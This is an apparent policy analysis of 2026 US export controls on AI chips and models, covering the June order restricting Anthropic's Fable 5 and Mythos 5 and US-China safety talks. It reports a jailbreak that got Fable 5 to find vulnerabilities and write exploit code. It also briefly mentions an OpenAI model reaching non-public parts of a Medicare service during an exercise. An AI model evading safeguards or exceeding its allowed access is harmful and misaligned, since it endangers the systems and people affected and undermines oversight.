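Singapore provides the best evidence that customer checks and remote-access rules cause less resentment than chip bans. It wanted to avoid losing the chips, and it volunteered to help with the checks. A willing host can turn an intrusive rule into a joint one, especially if its own officials take part in the inspections and learn what the Americans learn. But Singapore made its offer after the United States had imposed the licence requirement, so the offer does not show that it would have welcomed the checks on their own. The inspections would also fall mainly on companies suspected of serving China, which makes them easier for Singapore to accept than reports on its own researchers would be.

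The distinction matters less for China. Beijing sees a check designed to find Chinese customers so they can be refused as part of the ban. The January conditions let Chinese companies that passed keep their access, and they caused less public anger than the November rule. But they came with an offer to sell better chips, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conditions from that of the offer.

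The five features also distinguish between the measures.

| Feature | 2024 proposal | January 2026 conditions | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Stopping malicious cyber activity | Keeping chips from military and weapons users | Stopping military and intelligence uses, and evasion |
| Target | Foreign customers in general, with power to exclude some | Remote users tied to eight places | Companies from China, Macau and embargoed states, and buyers in five other countries |
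| Limits on own firms | Checks by American providers; separate reports by American developers | No limit on training at home | Reports on exempt American buyers; no limit on training at home |
| Consultation | Three months of comments on a draft | No comment period | Comments until 19 January 2027, with the rule already in force |
| Trade for money or concessions | None proposed | Attached to H200 sales, with a 25% charge | Access for Singapore under negotiation |

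The 2024 proposal looks most like a safety measure, even though its stated purpose was narrower than preventing a catastrophe. It would have applied to foreigners from friendly and hostile countries alike, and the American government was asking its own developers for similar information at the time. But only foreigners risked losing their accounts. The proposal never took effect, so nobody knows how other governments would have reacted to the first report on one of their laboratories.

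The November rule does worse on most of the features, above all because the country licence depends on a company's nationality. A careful Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence, while an American operator doesn't. BIS could reduce this difference by exempting any operator that accepts the same reporting and inspections, wherever it is based.

The talks with Singapore may show American motives more clearly than the text of the rule does. If Singaporean companies get chips in return for inspections and stricter customer checks, the United States will have relaxed the control because the risk of diversion had fallen. But if Singapore secures the chips by promising to invest in America or to stop buying from Huawei, its neighbours will conclude that the United States is using the control to extract other concessions.

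## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States had never applied export controls to an AI model already in use. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard. The order came closer to being a pure safety measure than any other American control on AI, but politicians in several allied countries took it as proof that Washington could cut off their access to American AI.

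### Access was already selective

Anthropic had been selective about foreign users since April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than human experts. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* hearing foreign diplomats complain that only Americans could take part at first.

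On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries access to Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026). They included the Japanese government and some Japanese banks, under an understanding with the US Treasury that Japan's finance minister described at a press conference (Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). The European Union waited longer for an offer of access, which Anthropic made in early June after weeks of negotiations. The June order withdrew that offer within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

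There was a good safety reason to limit access, since a tool that finds vulnerabilities for defenders also finds them for attackers. But a bank outside the programme still had to face attackers who might soon have something similar. Even before the order, foreign governments could therefore see that their cyber-defence depended partly on an American company and on good relations with Washington.

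### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's findings reached the government. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for Americans as well as foreigners, and the company resisted.

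Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order in an is-informed letter that arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered a French hospital, a Canadian working in Texas and many of Anthropic's own engineers, but not foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

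Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The exemption included those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had remained offline, returned worldwide the next day. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still working with the government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

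Lutnick attached conditions to the reversal and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company described a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and made four commitments:

- to give US agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards;
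- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

### Was the danger real?

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public defence at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other departments had not carried out a review and that the law did not require one.

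The general worry was reasonable, because if Fable 5's safeguards failed badly, anyone with an account might get something like Mythos 5's abilities. Some independent evidence also suggested that the safeguards might not hold. The Stack reported that, four days before news of the shutdown, a senior tester at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had described substantial progress towards a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

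Anthropic denied that Amazon's technique fit this description. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

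Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but these claims are specific, and others could check them by trying the same task on the same models. If the claims are right, the recall kept little from attackers that they didn't already have. That would make it a poor safety decision, but it could still have been sincere, because officials who see a frightening report on a Friday afternoon may overreact without wanting to coerce anybody.

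Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process. Four House members from both parties raised similar concerns in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. The second question matters a lot to foreign governments trying to judge the order's motive.

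The administration was already feuding with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some officials may have enjoyed punishing it. But OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models.

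### Why nationality?

In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis criticizes the use of a rule against foreigners to respond to a jailbreak. The terms of the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a French engineer protecting a power station. Christakis argues, however, that officials used nationality because export control was the only legal tool they had ready.

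He argues that a government that wanted everyone to stop using Fable 5 had no quick way to order it, but could ban foreigners and expect Anthropic to cut off everyone else. Export control law covers foreigners' access to technology and gives no obvious power over what Americans do at home. The emergency law behind most American sanctions requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it exempts informational materials. The Defense Production Act mainly lets a president direct companies to make things, and no US agency can recall an AI model the way it might recall a medicine.

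Even export control law was an awkward fit for the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used it to require licences for every foreigner in the world. The order also went against BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

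Christakis is persuasive about the first two weeks. If Washington had wanted to keep the best AI for Americans, it would hardly have let Americans lose it too. This argument explains the partial restoration less well. From 26 June Mythos 5 was available to American organisations but not to the Japanese banks or European agencies that also wanted it for defence. The government may have started with the organisations it knew best. But it also restored access for those organisations' foreign employees, so it evidently did not consider people dangerous because they held a foreign passport, and decided access by whether their employer was American.

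### The five features

Judged by its stated purpose, the order looks more like a safety measure than the chip rules do. American officials justified it by the risks of a particular model and did not say they wanted to preserve a lead over other countries. Lutnick made this slightly less clear when he announced the reversal, saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The risk officials cited was misuse by hackers, and nobody suggested that the model might escape human control.

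The target was mixed, because the department picked out two models for what they could do and then restricted them by nationality.

The order restrained an American company more than any of the chip rules did. Anthropic could still legally serve Americans, but in practice the order took its flagship product off the US market for over two weeks. A government concerned only with its national lead would have found that painful. But the order restricted only the release of a model, so Anthropic could keep training the next one.

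The lack of consultation was the worst part of how the United States handled the order. Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply, and allies had no notice. Secrecy before the order is easy to defend, since announcing a jailbreak invites people to look for it, but the silence afterwards is harder to defend. Four days after the order, Japan's finance minister was still waiting for an official explanation.

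The government lifted the order without charging a fee or asking foreign countries for anything. Anthropic's commitments on testing and jailbreaks are what a regulator worried about safety would want. But they directly benefit only the US government and give foreign agencies no testing rights.

The evidence favours a safety motive more for this order than for any of the chip rules. Washington also withdrew the order after the company dealt with the stated problem, which has not happened with any of the chip rules, although commercial pressure and weeks of lobbying may have contributed to the withdrawal.

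### How other governments reacted

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier objected that emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). She had said almost the same about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. That rule had favoured some EU countries, but the June order treated the Netherlands the same as North Korea.

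French politicians went further and agreed across party lines. Rennolds (2026), in *'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access*, quotes Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, accusing the US government of subjecting AI to "its logic of power". Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". Gabriel Attal, a candidate from the centre, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. These politicians were competing for votes, and a foreign government's ability to cut off AI access helps anyone campaigning on national independence.

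In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the order a "kill switch" and an extension of America's technological containment of China. It also described talk of catastrophic AI risk as a strategy by large technology companies to keep the best models for a few firms. This interpretation is more worrying for anyone who wants cooperation on safety. On this view, it would not have helped if Washington had explained the danger better, because the council distrusted the danger argument itself.

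Other allies were much less angry. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, a former central banker, compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks depended on each other in ways that few people had noticed. He could think well of American intentions and still mind that Washington had the power to cut off access, which is close to Jervis's point about the British navy.

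Japan worried more about the release than about losing access. At a press conference on 16 June, Katayama said that losing access was not necessarily a major issue, because Japan was still setting up its tests, but that three days of public release might already have increased the risk to banks, according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency. She wanted an explanation from Washington and treatment as good as any other country's. Japan had been in the programme for less than two weeks, so it had little to lose yet, but her response shows that an ally could accept that the danger was real and object mainly to the lack of explanation.

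The British government spent the weekend privately lobbying for an exemption while remaining polite in public. Ministers told the House of Lords that they were in touch with Washington, and one peer said that the Americans had no "sinister or hidden agenda". The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Al Carns, who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying.

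Kerry thinks the June order "brands allies as adversaries", and he compares the episode with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was at the Commerce Department. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The distinction between citizens and foreigners may be legally convenient in Washington, but foreigners tend to take offence at it.

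### Did anyone spend more money?

Many governments responded by calling for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that a foreign government can't switch off. Most of the spending that commentators linked to the US order came before it.

| Measure | When |
|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Fund, £500 million | Before June |
| Canada's "AI for All" strategy, $2.3 billion | 4 June |
| EU package favouring European firms in sensitive cloud and AI contracts | Early June |
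| UK AI hardware plan, £1.1 billion | The week of the order |
| Indian sovereign AI fund, $5 billion | Proposed after the order |

Only India's fund could be a response to the order, and The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* describes it as a proposal. The order may well have made the other plans easier to defend, and budgets take longer than 18 days to change. The sums also show how hard independence would be. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Meta alone is investing $125 billion this year and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, told the Lords that a British team could train a sovereign model for millions of pounds. Such a model might serve British hospitals well but would be unlikely to match Mythos 5 at finding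 vulnerabilities.

According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British government minister defined sovereignty differently, as leverage over parts of the supply chain through "technologies that no one else can live without". AI Frontiers similarly argues that Europe should offer the data centres American companies need, so that cutting Europe off would become expensive. If enough countries gain such leverage, they may deter each other from using it, or they may have more ways to hurt each other.

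### Did users switch to Chinese models?

The cheapest way to gain sovereignty is to download an open-weight model, and most of the best are Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the order pushed foreign users towards these models. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls".

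These companies and officials saw a marketing opportunity. But leading models take a long time to train, so the order affected, at most, when they released their models and how they described them.

The usage figures don't show that the order caused a shift either. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have happened before Fable 5 was publicly known, and Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare the weeks before and after 12 June. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, and developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most to switch models. Price explains much of the trend, because many businesses do not need the most capable model for ordinary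 tasks.

The order also gave users little reason to rush, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable to Fable 5, stayed available throughout. A slower effect is more plausible. A government choosing a model for its tax office in 2027 may give more weight to the chance of losing access to it, which would favour open weights even if the American model were better. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already built national models on Qwen.

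Open weights don't remove dependence altogether. The user still needs chips, which the United States can refuse to license, and will get future versions only if the developer publishes them. China's draft controls on model exports would exempt models already released but give its officials a say over later ones.

### Did foreign safety institutes lose access?

AISI tested both models before their release, so the order did not prevent the checks that matter most. But AISI's staff were foreign persons under the letter, and the order contained no exception for the institute. Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those that lost out. The interruption was an odd result for a safety measure, because AISI had been finding weaknesses in the safeguards that worried Washington.

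A clearer loss came in September, when no export control was in force. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, though it gave it to comparable American bodies, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration, but Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, so its motive is unconfirmed.

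At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also began testing Mythos 5 that September, three months after the EU was first offered access, but could not yet test Mythos 5.1. These delays and one missed model do not amount to a general exclusion. But AISI has no legal right to test American models, and Anthropic's June commitments gave US agencies the early access that the British could only request.

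### Chinese customers and the dispute over copying

Chinese companies had much less access to lose in June, because Anthropic had already excluded them. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from China or other places where it doesn't offer its services, wherever those companies operated. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state's intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones.

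This weakens the French council's view that the June order was mainly a move against China. Chinese developers using Fable 5 were probably doing so through false identities or intermediaries. The shutdown stopped them too, but most of the foreigners who lost legitimate access lived in countries that Anthropic was willing to serve.

The council was right that the US government cares about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

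The Chinese defence is partly correct. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors. Doing it through accounts opened under false names would be harder to defend. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a copy can have the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and a company that publishes the copy cannot recall it.

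American officials also have a competitive reason to object. One told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, selling access to a model gives away part of the lead that chip controls protect, and Washington will be tempted to treat foreign customers as possible leaks. Companies could limit the damage by looking for the unusual patterns of questions that distillation requires. That would catch copiers of any nationality without cutting off ordinary foreign customers, such as a Canadian hospital.

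## Has safety cooperation suffered?

American and Chinese officials have held at least two rounds of talks on AI since the chip controls began in October 2022, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also made promises about AI at several summits. The promises are modest, and none provides for inspections or limits what either country may build. Resentment of the controls might explain this, but quarrels over Taiwan or tariffs might explain it equally well, and perhaps neither government wanted to go further anyway.

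### Controls and meetings side by side

The table lists the main meetings and what the United States had done to Chinese technology companies shortly before each one.

| Meeting | What Washington had just done | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 November 2023 | Widened the chip rules (29 days before) | Agreement to hold AI talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Revoked licences to supply Huawei (7 days) | Exchange of views |
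| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Reportedly told TSMC to stop supplying AI chips to Chinese customers (5 days) | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| South Korea, 30 October 2025 | Extended its blacklist to companies that listed firms own (31 days) | No agreement on AI |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Imposed sanctions and alleged AI theft (shortly before) | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
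| New York and Washington, 20–25 September 2026 | Accused six Chinese companies of copying models (12 days) | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips (3 days) | Principle on military AI, and guardrails still to be written |

The Geneva talks lasted a day and produced no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. This is the clearest case of Chinese diplomats bringing the controls into a meeting about AI risk, but they still attended and discussed the risks as well.

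In Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither government defined control, so an officer with four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might count as being in control. Neither country offered the other a way to check that it was keeping to the statement.

Nothing comparable followed in 2025. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation about AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

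### What the 2026 summits produced

Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his administration had sanctioned Chinese satellite-imagery firms and oil refineries. His science adviser had also accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The visit went ahead, and the presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Stan (2026) was unimpressed in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noting that the presidents had signed nothing and that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping in September.

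The dialogue began in New York on 20 September. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. By the next day, China had not said whether it accepted Bessent's proposal.

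Safety cooperation had suffered by 26 September, although Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The governments disagreed even about what to call the technology. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

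EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. These gaps would matter after an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese health database, American officials might see a minor accident and Chinese officials an attack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

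In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in the dialogue on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither topic.

The most specific promise from Shenzhen is known mainly from Bessent, who described it in two ways on the American channel CNBC. In the first version, humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. If a commander launched a swarm of drones in the morning and the drones chose their own targets in the afternoon, that would satisfy the second version but arguably break the first. Udinmwen (2026) notes in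 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting is vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry said that Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism.

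Some news reports also said that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase seems to come from Trump, who used it in an interview with the American broadcaster NBC on the day of the meeting. He added that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported. The guardrails were therefore a plan to write rules that did not yet exist.

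It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue due in November. The two governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen and may have decided that this was enough, but their meeting lasted an hour and also covered soybeans and Iran, so it was a poor substitute for a discussion among specialists.

### Do controls stop talks?

A new control doesn't make talks impossible. Five meetings in the table (California, Geneva, Lima, South Korea and Shenzhen) took place within about a month of a new American restriction on Chinese access to technology, and China cancelled none of them. Trump came closer to cancelling one than Xi did. In October 2025 he wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea, because China had just announced its rare-earth controls.

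But five meetings is a small sample. If each restriction had a one-in-five chance of making China cancel, all five meetings would go ahead about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the chance were one in two, all five would go ahead only about 3% of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence that restrictions don't usually make China cancel, but it is consistent with their occasionally doing so. Four of the five were also meetings between presidents, who had many other reasons to attend, whereas a working group of AI testers would be easier to cancel.

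The September talks are better evidence than the dates. Stanciuc describes the chip controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The United States refused to discuss them, and within a week China accepted the incident channel anyway. If China had been making safety cooperation conditional on chips, this was an obvious moment to say so. It may have wanted the channel more than it wanted to press that condition.

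Controls could also do harm by keeping officials from planning meetings, which would not show up as a cancellation. The obvious place to look for this effect is the long gap between the Geneva talks and the next round. In that time, the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule and banned sales of the H20 chip to China. But it also held an election and changed its government, and both countries raised tariffs above 100%. Washington began to loosen the chip rules in July 2025, but the official AI dialogue did not resume for more than a year after that. Chinese officials do not seem to have publicly named the controls as the reason for the gap.

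Xiao, a Tsinghua scholar, comes closest to naming the controls as an obstacle. Xiao considers the main barriers to cooperation political, writes that progress in official talks probably depends on some minimum of mutual confidence, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Ten weeks later, the United States announced its remote-access curbs three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents still met, hugged and praised each other, but their warm greetings are little evidence of the substantive progress Xiao was writing about. Xiao is also an academic, not a negotiator, and the article criticises Beijing too, for failing to set out a clear agenda of its own.

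### When China did suspend talks

China has publicly broken off safety talks over a separate dispute. On 17 July 2024 its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions with the United States about a new round of talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan and said responsibility lay entirely with Washington. The two governments had held their first such talks in almost five years the previous November.

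China is therefore willing to give up a channel meant to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and to explain why in public. It also suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese officials have complained about the chip controls for four years without suspending an AI dialogue. This suggests that they care more about Taiwan than about chips, or at least that they consider Taiwan a better reason to suspend talks.

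The official explanation is open to doubt. American officials had complained before the suspension that China was not responding seriously to their proposals for reducing nuclear risks. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and was expanding it, so it had little to gain from talks that might reveal or limit its plans. The arms sales may have given it an excuse to stop. If so, even an explicit statement that one dispute has blocked progress on another is weaker evidence than it looks.

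Four months into the suspension of arms-control talks, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. A bad relationship may therefore block detailed negotiations but still let the presidents announce a principle. If chip controls have the same effect, counting summits would miss most of the harm to safety cooperation.

### Do controls make talks shallower?

So far the United States and China have agreed on principles and a way to contact each other. They have not agreed to test models together, much less to verify limits on development. It is unclear whether the controls are to blame, because the two governments had no official AI dialogue before the chip controls of October 2022 to compare these results with.

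The controls could limit the talks in at least two ways. One is distrust, as in the earlier example of an observer who would accept a hotline but refuse a limit on development. The other would apply even if China didn't mind the controls, because a government that wants to keep its lead has to worry about what its experts might reveal.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could help someone train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who can't buy enough chips. An American researcher who shared such a design with a Chinese colleague to make AI safer might therefore weaken the chip controls. RAND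 suggests that it might be safer for the United States to discuss risk management and incident reporting instead of technical matters.

One objection is that China's researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. This position is reasonable, and it means that the country imposing the controls can deliberately keep cooperation shallow. The incident channel and the principle on military AI are roughly what someone following RAND's advice would have proposed.

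The public record of 2026 also points more to American reluctance than to Chinese resentment. On the morning of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged him that day to accept safeguards and keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted. If the chip controls had made China unwilling to discuss safety, Xi would probably have been the one to resist.

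Xi risked little by asking for safeguards, since he knew Trump would probably refuse them. China's written account of the September agreements also gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Beijing might have been just as reluctant if Bessent had asked to inspect specific data centres.

ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That was also a stated aim of the chip controls. So the controls and the shallow talks probably have a common cause, and would tend to appear together even if neither affected the other.

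Both governments also chose an odd setting for the dialogue, their economic and trade consultation mechanism. China's commerce ministry described the September round as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A treasury secretary, a vice-premier and two trade negotiators led the talks. Unlike AI researchers, they have the authority to make a deal, but they also have tariffs and farm exports to bargain over and may treat safety as one more item to trade. Putting AI talks under the trade mechanism makes this more likely, even if chip controls stay off the agenda.

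### Cooperation beyond the two governments

American policy at the United Nations changed while the chip controls stayed in force, which allows a rough comparison of cooperation there before and after the change. In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

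The chip controls had been in place for well over a year when China co-sponsored the American resolution. The later shift was mostly on the American side and followed a change of president. The resolutions were not binding, so co-sponsoring them required little commitment, but the example suggests that domestic politics in Washington affects this kind of cooperation more than Chinese anger about chips does.

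The network of government AI safety institutes has done more practical work. Its founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. RAND noted two months later that China had no official national equivalent of the American institute, although several Chinese organisations did similar work and some of their leading staff favoured international cooperation. A group of these organisations formed a Chinese counterpart in February 2025, but China remained outside the network.

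The network's other members are a better test of whether chip controls caused resentment. Two months after that first meeting, the AI Diffusion Rule put Singapore and Kenya in the middle group of countries for access to chips, below countries such as Norway. Singapore nevertheless led a round of joint testing on AI agents later in 2025, so the ranking evidently did not put its researchers off. But the rule's cap never took effect there. The network later dropped the word "safety" from its name, which had more to do with political fashion than with chips.

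Britain has a stronger complaint than Singapore because the American order of June 2026 interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's work on two Anthropic models. The US-China talks show no such direct loss, because the two governments had no joint technical work to interrupt.

Chinese and Western scientists have kept meeting. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought leading researchers together in England in October 2023, two weeks after the United States widened its chip rules, and again in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Researchers can agree on these red lines without government permission, but the red lines aren't binding unless governments act.

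Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and asks for venues where they need not fear that taking part will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Visa rules and security investigations probably limit this contact more than chip licences do, though all three come from the same suspicion. The loss may be serious, because earlier contact has helped safety cooperation before. RAND points out that American experts already knew their Soviet counterparts when the United States shared nuclear safety devices with Moscow, whereas a lack of earlier contact made similar cooperation with China and Pakistan harder.

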